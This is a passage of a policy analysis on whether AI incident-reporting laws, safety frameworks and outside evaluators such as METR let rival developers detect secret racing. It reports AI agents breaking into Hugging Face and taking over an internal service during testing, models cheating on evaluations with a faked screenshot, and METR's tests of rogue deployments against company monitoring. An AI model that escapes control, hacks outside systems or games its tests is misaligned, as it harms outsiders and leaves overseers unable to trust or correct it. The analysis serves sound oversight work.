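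Hugging Face, the victim, was the fastest source of information about the breach. It had stopped the attack and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have told the state itself. However, the state must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public, and Hugging Face could not have named the developer on 16 July.

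OpenAI made its first statement a day after it found the connection, which is faster than California's usual 15-day deadline or the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. It took longer to release details. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company said the next day that it would publish a technical report, as other AI executives pressed for more information. The public learned about the warning signs from late May three months after OpenAI's staff had noticed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* drew on that technical report, so even this news depended on OpenAI being willing to publish it.

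The outside assessment did not cover the missed warnings. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation process. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the assessment at 91 pages and OpenAI's report at 37, so both contained far more than a state incident report would.

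State attorneys general can demand documents that a company does not want to release, but they were slower. Fifteen states asked OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama issued a subpoena in the last week of August, about six weeks after the break-in. California's attorney general also issued a subpoena (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and later sued. The suit blames the breach on OpenAI's lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit may bring out more facts, but too late for a rival deciding whether to keep holding back.

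Other American disclosure laws would not have reliably filled the gap. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). State laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Neither duty depends on how an AI model behaved, and a company that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear obligation to tell anyone. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

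### What one breach can show about detection

The Hugging Face breach tests only whether an unreleased model that harms an outsider triggers a mandatory report. It doesn't directly measure q, the probability of detecting a breach of restraint, because it was an accident during a test, and OpenAI could have had the same accident while pacing.

Although it is only one case, the breach is fairly strong evidence that California's mandatory alarm is unreliable for incidents of this kind. The failure came from the rule's definition, which left it unclear whether the breach was covered. The definition would leave the same doubt about a similar break-in next year if it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage. A chance failure would be much weaker evidence, because even an alarm that worked 95% of the time would fail once in twenty cases.

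The breach is much weaker evidence about how often the facts come out in other ways, because it had an outside victim that noticed it and wanted to talk about it. Agents took over OpenAI's internal service in late June, before they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't publish a detailed account of the takeover until August. Without the later break-in, competitors might not have heard about the takeover at all. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, including three companies' systems in Anthropic's case. There were clearly more incidents than the public knew about in July, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many are still hidden.

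Incident reports could still help reveal racing if developers that rush have more accidents. Suppose that a developer has a reportable incident in 5% of quarters when it holds back and in 15% when it races. If every incident becomes public, then p = 0.05 and q = 0.15. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), restraint requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.95 per quarter. The minimum rises to 0.98 if only half of the incidents become public, and to 0.995 if only one in ten does. These accident rates are invented, but under most plausible rates an incident alarm would deter only very patient developers, because even a reckless developer gets through most quarters without a serious accident.

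Competitors learned more about OpenAI's pace from its voluntary account than they would have from the legally required report. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work in groups of agents. It also said that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. A rival that believed this would have had a reason to slow down too. But rivals had only OpenAI's word for the pause, because the outside assessors had not seen the company's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

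## Who can see the reports, and whether rivals can act on them

OpenAI's competitors learned about the Hugging Face breach from the two companies involved. An official report probably would not have reached them, because California's SB 53 keeps reports on internal models confidential. The documents that rivals can read contain little information about a model before its release.

### Where each document goes

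California's Office of Emergency Services runs a separate, confidential channel for internal-use summaries. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the office must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know." The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request state documents. Incident reports and reports by certain employees about dangers at their own company are also exempt.

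Under SB 53, the state may forward incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering any risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list internal-use summaries among the documents the state may forward, so more officials can read about an accident than about the risks of a model that has not yet caused one.

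From 2027, the office must also write a yearly report on critical safety incidents for the Legislature and the Governor. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information and does not have to mention internal-use summaries. If the office reviews an incident just after finishing one report, the incident will not appear for almost a year. Rivals might then learn that some developer had an accident, but they would not know which developer to respond to.

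Safety frameworks and transparency reports are public, but developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify what they remove. A developer could plausibly call its computing budget for internal research a trade secret and withhold one of the best clues to how fast it is progressing.

| Document | Who receives it | What rivals can see |
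|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary (California) | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services who need to know | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident report (California) | The same office, which may forward it within government | At most, anonymised yearly information from 2027 |
| Safety framework (California) | Everyone | The text, with redactions |
| Transparency report (California) | Everyone | The text, with redactions, once the developer deploys the model |
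| Model Report (EU Code of Practice) | The AI Office | At most, a summary |

### What a regulator could do with a confidential report

Rivals cannot respond to a confidential summary, however candid it is. But the regulator learns from it and might be able to act on the rivals' behalf.

A regulator could discourage racing most directly by punishing it. Developers would then hold back because they feared the regulator, and what they knew about each other would matter much less. But SB 53 sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. The Attorney General can sue over a missing or misleading report, but not over an honest one that describes a race. The EU's AI Office can impose much larger fines and keep a model off the market, but only if it finds a breach of the AI Act, which does not prohibit developing AI quickly.

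A regulator could instead warn the other developers. If it warned only some of them, a developer that had heard nothing might retaliate against the wrong company. A public warning naming the suspect would avoid this. Rivals would not need to read the underlying report, since in Naghizadeh and Liu's model the monitor publishes only its judgement of each firm. If rivals trusted the regulator to warn them, a quarter without a warning could also give them some reassurance.

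The agency could also publish a coarse indicator that named nobody, but this would lose a lot of information. Suppose it monitors five developers, catches a breach half the time, and wrongly suspects each honest developer in 10% of quarters. If it announces only whether it suspects anyone, it raises an alarm in 41% of quarters when all five hold back and in 67% when one of them races. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), restraint fails at any discount factor below 1, because it requires an alarm to be more than twice as likely when one developer races as when all five hold back.

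Publishing the number of suspects would be better. Rivals could ignore a single suspect and race only after a quarter with two or more, which would make restraint possible if δ were at least 0.97 per quarter. Naming the suspects would let rivals respond to each one individually, but a suspect would then have to accept falling behind for a while.

A detection rate of one-half is optimistic, because the agency would have to infer a developer's pace from a summary of catastrophic risks. It is also unclear whether California's office could publish its verdict. The need-to-know rule protects the reports themselves, so publishing a one-word verdict based on them might be lawful, but a cautious agency would probably want the Legislature's permission first. New York's office is in a better position because it can consider new publication requirements.

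### Sharing between governments

Arnold and Llerena find it "confusing" that some state laws restrict the sharing of information from internal-use assessments. They argue that these assessments are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, an area where states often lack the necessary resources and expertise. For example, if an assessment revealed a surprising advance in automated AI research, the federal government might need to know even though no reportable incident had occurred.

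States could also share more with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending confidential reports through a platform already used for financial regulation. This would suit New York because its new AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services. For transatlantic sharing, Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, which permits exchanges with countries that have confidentiality agreements with the European Commission and EU member states.

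Agencies that pooled their files could check whether a developer had given each of them the same account. They could also compare developers, which would make an unusual acceleration easier to spot. But only officials would share this information, so competitors would learn nothing from it. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to inform the public where appropriate, partly because outside experts contributed so much to the analysis of the Hugging Face breach. The power to make information public would matter more to rivals than any of the confidential channels.

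### What Anthropic published about Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed an unreleased model in a public report that its competitors could read. This Risk Report, a long assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models, described an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release the model but was not slowing development broadly.

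*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives some of the scores. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The blogger suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic meant it for internal work and did not give it many general skills. A competitor worried about automated research would presumably pay more attention to the score on the researcher test.

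SB 53 does not require a developer to give even the state this much detail. The report also included unflattering information that a company trying only to reassure its rivals would be unlikely to publish. A competitor looking for signs of restraint would have found a better research model and a statement that development was continuing. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers don't intend, from "very low" to "low."

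The information was at least 30 days old when Axios wrote about it on 14 August, because the report covered the company's models and conduct only up to 15 July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, Risk Reports appear every three to six months, and the cutoff for each can fall as much as 30 days before publication. A model that staff began using just after one cutoff could therefore stay out of the reports for about seven months.

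The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analyzed publicly. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.7 and a time unit of one year, developers could sustain restraint with a lag of up to 72 days. The 30-day deadline would fall within that limit if Anthropic made its determination promptly, but a seven-month wait would exceed it.

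Anthropic had introduced the 30-day cutoff on 8 July, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report. It reasonably wanted to make thorough reports easier to produce, and expected the change to do so. But the change also shows that a company reporting voluntarily can lengthen the delay before outsiders learn about its models. The policy also lets Anthropic redact trade secrets and technical details if it discloses each redaction and tries to explain it briefly.

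### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies' safety frameworks give some idea of how they would respond to a signal about a rival. Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0 replaced this promise with separate lists of what Anthropic would do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer.

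Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. Competitors could see immediately that the company had weakened its promise, but they had to wait six weeks to learn about the model.

The current version, 3.4, contains two promises to delay AI development when necessary. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

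The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise depends on how far behind rivals are, regardless of what they do to catch up, so it is not a trigger strategy. It would lapse even if a competitor caught up while taking every precaution.

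Anthropic's second promise is closer to a trigger strategy. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at or near this level can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying its own work if necessary. But a developer following a trigger strategy holds back until it sees evidence of a breach, whereas Anthropic's promise takes effect only after Anthropic sees evidence of good conduct. If even one of these competitors keeps its internal models hidden, the promise doesn't apply, though a trigger strategy would still call for restraint.

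Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. Some of that information is in its competitors' internal-use summaries, which describe how a developer assesses catastrophic risk, though they are poor evidence of how fast it is moving. California receives these summaries but does not share them with rival developers, who could use them to decide whether to match a competitor's caution.

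If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it may also partly justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add relatively little to it. It must then publish its comparison with competitors, subject to redactions. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

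The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it promised to remain more protective than the other developer. As in a trigger strategy, the safeguards would stay in place until a rival did something. But the trigger was a release, so a rival could use a dangerous model internally for months without setting it off. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was vaguer, saying that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

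These clauses set out when a company may relax or must match, but none commits the company to a definite response if a rival races. A competitor could guess that Anthropic would speed up if others did, but not what evidence it would need or how quickly it would react. After Anthropic announced temporary pauses in late summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions." Predictability matters for deterrence because a developer must be able to foresee the response before it decides to race.

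### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a formal agreement to pause AI development could be treated this way. A company that decides by itself to slow down raises little concern because it has made no agreement. The same reasoning should protect developers that read each other's public reports and respond independently, even if they end up moving as slowly as an agreement would have required. Mandatory reports have an advantage over voluntary ones because a developer that publishes to comply with the law is not inviting its rivals to coordinate.

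Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause more effective but would also help prove that an agreement existed. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Companies also cannot count on safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

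Even public statements can lead to lawsuits. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

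Whatever its merits, the lawsuit shows a problem with trigger strategies. A threat to race deters rivals only if they know about it, but if a company announces its strategy and a rival responds favorably, plaintiffs can cite the exchange as an agreement. Responding to public reports without announcing a strategy is legally safer but does less to deter a breach.

AI companies have asked the government for antitrust exemptions. In his September essay, Amodei requested a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, though Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies sought a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration suspected them of trying to shut out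 competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

Some cooperation takes place without an antitrust exemption. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about Chinese attempts to train models on their models' outputs. They did so through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Exchanging figures on their own research speed would probably be much riskier, because those figures could help them coordinate how much each develops. Later in the same month as Bloomberg's report, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said that his staff discussed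 information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day," according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

### Developers outside these laws

These reporting laws can do little to reveal models that Chinese competitors keep in China. New York's law covers only models with a connection to the state. The EU might have jurisdiction over a Chinese company that sells a model in Europe, but it would struggle to inspect a different model that never leaves the company's data centres. California would have the same difficulty, even if it had jurisdiction over the company.

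Government projects are even harder to monitor. A government laboratory without customers would presumably fall below the revenue threshold in the state laws, so it would not have to file a summary of its internal use even if the laws otherwise applied to it. Secret work for the American government could also stay hidden from rivals, because SB 53 makes an exception where its requirements conflict with a federal contract.

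An outsider that keeps racing makes restraint less attractive to the developers that report. In the two-developer example, with a detection probability of 0.5 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.77. If holding back lets an outsider catch up, and this lowers each developer's payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 2 while leaving the other payoffs unchanged, the required δ rises to 0.97. If the payoff from mutual restraint falls below 1.8, no developer that discounts the future will hold back, even though the two can monitor each other as well as before.

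If no one could assess a Chinese laboratory near the threshold, that alone could also keep Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures from taking effect, even if the laboratory were careful and OpenAI and Google published everything.

Amodei leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to the third step of the September plan and acknowledges that verifying their compliance would be hard. In November, he again combined this step with strict export controls. If the controls kept Chinese developers far enough behind, American companies could slow down without knowing exactly what those developers were doing. But they would still need to judge the size of their lead, and released models aren't enough for that because a developer may have more capable ones it hasn't released.

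Amodei also welcomed the White House's steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could warn the American government about a dangerous accident in a Chinese laboratory. Like other incident reporting, though, it would not reveal racing that caused no accidents.

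## How developers could avoid or dilute reporting, and which checks counter it

A developer covered by the state laws can still leave much of its internal work out of its reports, often without breaking a rule. Some gaps in the laws mean that no informative report is required, which lowers the detection probability, while others delay the report and lengthen the observation lag. Kwon and Casper, as well as Arnold and Llerena, have described several of these gaps, but neither pair documents a developer using one on purpose.

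### Capable models below the computing threshold

SB 53 applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and developers no longer need that many to build a leading model. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

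The legal count also includes later training, as the California Department of Technology notes. Suppose a company spends 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on a model and then updates it three times, at 0.1 × 10²⁶ each. The third update brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and makes it a frontier model. If the company instead trains each new version from scratch, the count starts again. It could train ten models of 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, using eight times the threshold in total, without any of them counting as a frontier model.

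If Anthropic counted training compute the way SB 53 does, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were outside the law. It would not have had to give California a summary of their internal use before release or a transparency report at release, so rivals would have had to wait for the release to learn about them. However, the total under the law could be higher than Anthropic's if several models shared one original training run and Anthropic counted only the training added for each.

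Efficient training is the most likely explanation for the low figures, since a company trying to hide below the threshold would be unlikely to announce that it was there. Anthropic also remains a frontier developer if any of its models exceeds the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed it. But Nesov also guesses that training methods became about three times as efficient in 2026, so a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now need only about 10²⁶. If he is right, the law could soon fail to cover models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

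Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher," creates another gap. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that developers could bypass SB 53 this way unless the state counts the teacher's training too. The gap is smaller for monitoring internal models, because a teacher that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train is still a frontier model even if the company never sells it, and any assessment of the risks of using it internally still belongs in the quarterly summary.

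Curl also asks how to count the computing power used to train a model that a company builds on someone else's published weights. The statute seems to include the original training, but Alibaba did not disclose how much computing power it used for its open-weight model Qwen. If a company fine-tunes Qwen, the company and the state may not know whether it has become a frontier developer.

California's check is a yearly review of the definitions by the Department of Technology. For the first review, the department said it would consider only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's statement. The department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, so a new threshold would take even longer. Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models are covered. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but concluded after Kaplan's statement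 that several of them probably took less than a third of that.

### When internal use starts to count

A large developer can set its own test for "extensive" internal use, such as use by half of its technical staff. Ten researchers could then run thousands of copies of a new model continuously to design its successor, and the company would not count this as extensive use until it gave everyone else access months later. This would delay the company's review of its risk assessments and increase the observation lag.

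Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to close this gap. A law could base the reporting requirement on whether the company relies on a model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Or it could require reporting when the total computing power used to run the model passes a threshold. The second test would cover the ten researchers, because running thousands of copies takes a lot of computing power however few people are in charge. It would also be easier to verify, but it could catch a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that does little.

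The research exemptions in the EU AI Act can be more damaging because they may remove the duty to report altogether. A model that helps build its successor is both a research project and a working tool, and its developer has a strong incentive to call it research. Kwon and Casper warn that a narrow exemption could burden ordinary experiments, while a broad one would be easy to exploit. Their test, based on the work a model does, would also help here because it would cover any model the company depends on, even one labeled research.

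Location matters less for the American companies. A company could try to keep a new model outside New York's law by blocking its staff in the state from using it. This would hide little if the company still had to send California a quarterly summary, but it would avoid New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and any further reporting requirements that New York's office adds. An official could check whether staff in New York had really been blocked by inspecting the model's access logs, which would show where employees had used it.

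### Small changes and weak assessments

Companies can change an internal model every day because no customer depends on a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company will have disclosed nothing new if it judged each change immaterial. It may also have split the system into several variants that are developing differently.

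If a company ignored any change below 5%, it could make forty improvements of 2% in one quarter, which would compound to a factor of 2.2, without having to report any of them. The gains would then go unobserved until the next scheduled assessment. A simple remedy would be to measure each change from the last version the company reported, so that small steps add up. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep records of every modification, which officials could inspect.

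The next assessment may not reveal much either. Arnold and Llerena point out that requiring companies to report assessments, without setting a minimum standard for them, gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. This makes detection less likely, because a developer that has not measured how much its models speed up research has nothing to summarise and can truthfully say it found no problem. They propose minimum requirements for assessments.

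Assessments can be weak even when a company publishes them voluntarily. METR (2026) reviewed the treatment of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage than Anthropic had considered. These faults don't show that Anthropic was trying to mislead anyone, but a state official who saw only a summary of such an assessment could not have found them.

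Models can also distort their own test results. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report in which models "routinely attempted to cheat" on the hardest tests. One model, asked to update a web app, produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. An honest company could therefore unknowingly report a misleading score.

Companies can reduce even a rigorous assessment to a bland summary. The laws do not require them to send the test data or describe their methods, so the agencies have to take each summary at face value. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring both, under confidentiality rules. The agencies would then need staff who can interpret the material. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One co-author has since joined the state's Office of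 Emergency Services, which receives the summaries.

### What a fine adds to deterrence

The two-developer example shows how much a fine matters. Suppose one unit of payoff is worth $100 million a quarter, so a developer that races alone for a quarter gains $200 million. With the alarm used earlier (q = 0.5 and p = 0.1), restraint requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.769. If the developer must also skip its internal-use summary to hide the race, and is certain to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million, the required δ falls to 0.768. A certain fine of $100 million would reduce it to 0.588.

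California's fines are too small to deter much by themselves, although bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost a company far more. Small fines lower the chance of detecting a secret lead because a developer loses little by filing late or leaving something out. Kwon and Casper suggest fines in proportion to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, and a ban on releasing new products until a company shows that its internal use complies. The ban would probably be the strongest deterrent because it threatens the income that a secret lead is supposed to bring.

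### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had described the model as OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

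OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests.

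Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The dispute about wording was left unresolved, and the legal case could also depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

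The Midas Project could base its complaint on a comparison of OpenAI's framework with its conduct because OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and published a safety report. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own programmers, it could have interpreted the framework in the same way, and nobody outside the company would have known.

This is an allegation, and the other cases do not prove evasion either. Efficient training could explain why Claude models fell below the threshold. METR criticized the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, and OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach. But the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that developers comply, because the most relevant reports are confidential. If five developers had each evaded a duty once, and each evasion had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that none became public.

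### Employees and auditors

An evasion would usually come to light only if someone inside the company exposed it. The next table compares what three kinds of insider could find, assuming that the embedded evaluator has continuing access and that the company does not withhold the relevant data.

| Way of avoiding or diluting a report | Employee protected by SB 53 | Auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Embedded evaluator |
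|---|---|---|---|
| Training just below the threshold | Nothing unlawful to report | Outside the audit | Can find it |
| Narrow test for "extensive" use | Only if the company breaks its own test | Only if the company breaks its own test | Can find it |
| Many small changes | Only if the framework required a new assessment | Only if the framework required a new assessment | Can find it |
| Skipped assessment | Can report it if the framework required it | Can find it if the framework required it | Can find it |
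| False summary | Can report it | Can probably find it | Can find it |

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. An engineer who plans training runs may be the first to know that the company has started to race, but might not qualify.

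The chance that someone reports a false summary depends heavily on how many employees are protected. Suppose that each protected employee who knows about the false summary has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given quarter, independently of the others. With 20 such employees, the chance that at least one reports it is 46%. With five, it is 14%. These numbers are invented, and colleagues' decisions are rarely independent, but any narrowing of the rules makes detection less likely.

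Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on any investigation. Kwon and Casper say New York's law has no equivalent protections. They consider whistleblowers essential because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. But an employee has to notice the problem, understand why it matters legally and accept a risk to their career. Reports to the state also stay confidential, so they help rivals only if the state then acts publicly.

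The penalty for false statements depends on this kind of inside evidence, because an official who reads a false summary has nothing to compare it with, and competitors who might spot the lie cannot read it. The penalty is useful against a company that invents a safety test, since an employee or auditor could show that the test never took place, but it is of little use against vague statements. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also makes the penalty easier to avoid, as the argument over OpenAI's framework suggests.

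Illinois's yearly audits should be better at catching a skipped assessment, since the auditor does not have to wait for an employee to come forward. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and the reporting rules, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The company also hires the auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. And a company that began to race just after one audit would not face another for about a year.

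California has also passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, which may eventually make auditors more competent. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, however, the laws do not yet require an audit of any model, and the auditor registry does not have to be fully operating until January 2029, a year after Illinois's audit rule takes effect.

### METR's work inside the companies

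An embedded evaluator can assess more than the company's own framework covers. In its pilot assessment, published in May 2026, METR examined "rogue deployments," in which AI agents run without their developer's permission.

A METR tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the tester had to imagine being an evil Claude and find a way to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. A company can't easily pass this kind of test with a well-written document, because its monitoring has to work against someone who is trying to defeat it. METR has also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

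The pilot was still a poor check on racing. It assessed whether agents could escape control, but a company with excellent monitoring could still be developing at full speed. It also covered only one month. Participation was voluntary, so a developer that planned to race could decline the next invitation, though its absence might make rivals suspicious.

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic came much closer to what rivals would need to know, because it measured how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use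 of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment. Unlike an ordinary auditor, it did not rely on the company for income, though it still needed the company to grant it access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

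Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. This could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to the tests than others did. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very unsure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also highlights METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent progress from accelerating further.

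In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh, a pacing firm develops at half of full speed, so a firm that switches to racing doubles its speed. But the doubling METR found does not show that Anthropic broke any restraint, because METR compared it with Anthropic's own past, when the company had made no commitment to pace. Rivals would have to agree on how fast a pacing developer should improve before they could treat a speedup as a breach.

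Rivals would also need an answer sooner. METR's estimate uses about a year of recent scores. If models arrive at a steady rate, an estimate of growth from only three months of scores would be about eight times as uncertain, and a doubling of the growth rate could easily go undetected. METR published its findings on 5 November, 85 days after its work began. In the earlier example with a critical lag of 72 days, a developer that started racing on METR's first day would already have gained enough by then to make the breach worthwhile. A permanent evaluator could report more often, but would still have to wait for enough data.

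Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are a useful safeguard because a company that suddenly redacted more would reveal that something had changed. They would work better if companies and evaluators agreed in advance on a few figures that nobody could redact.

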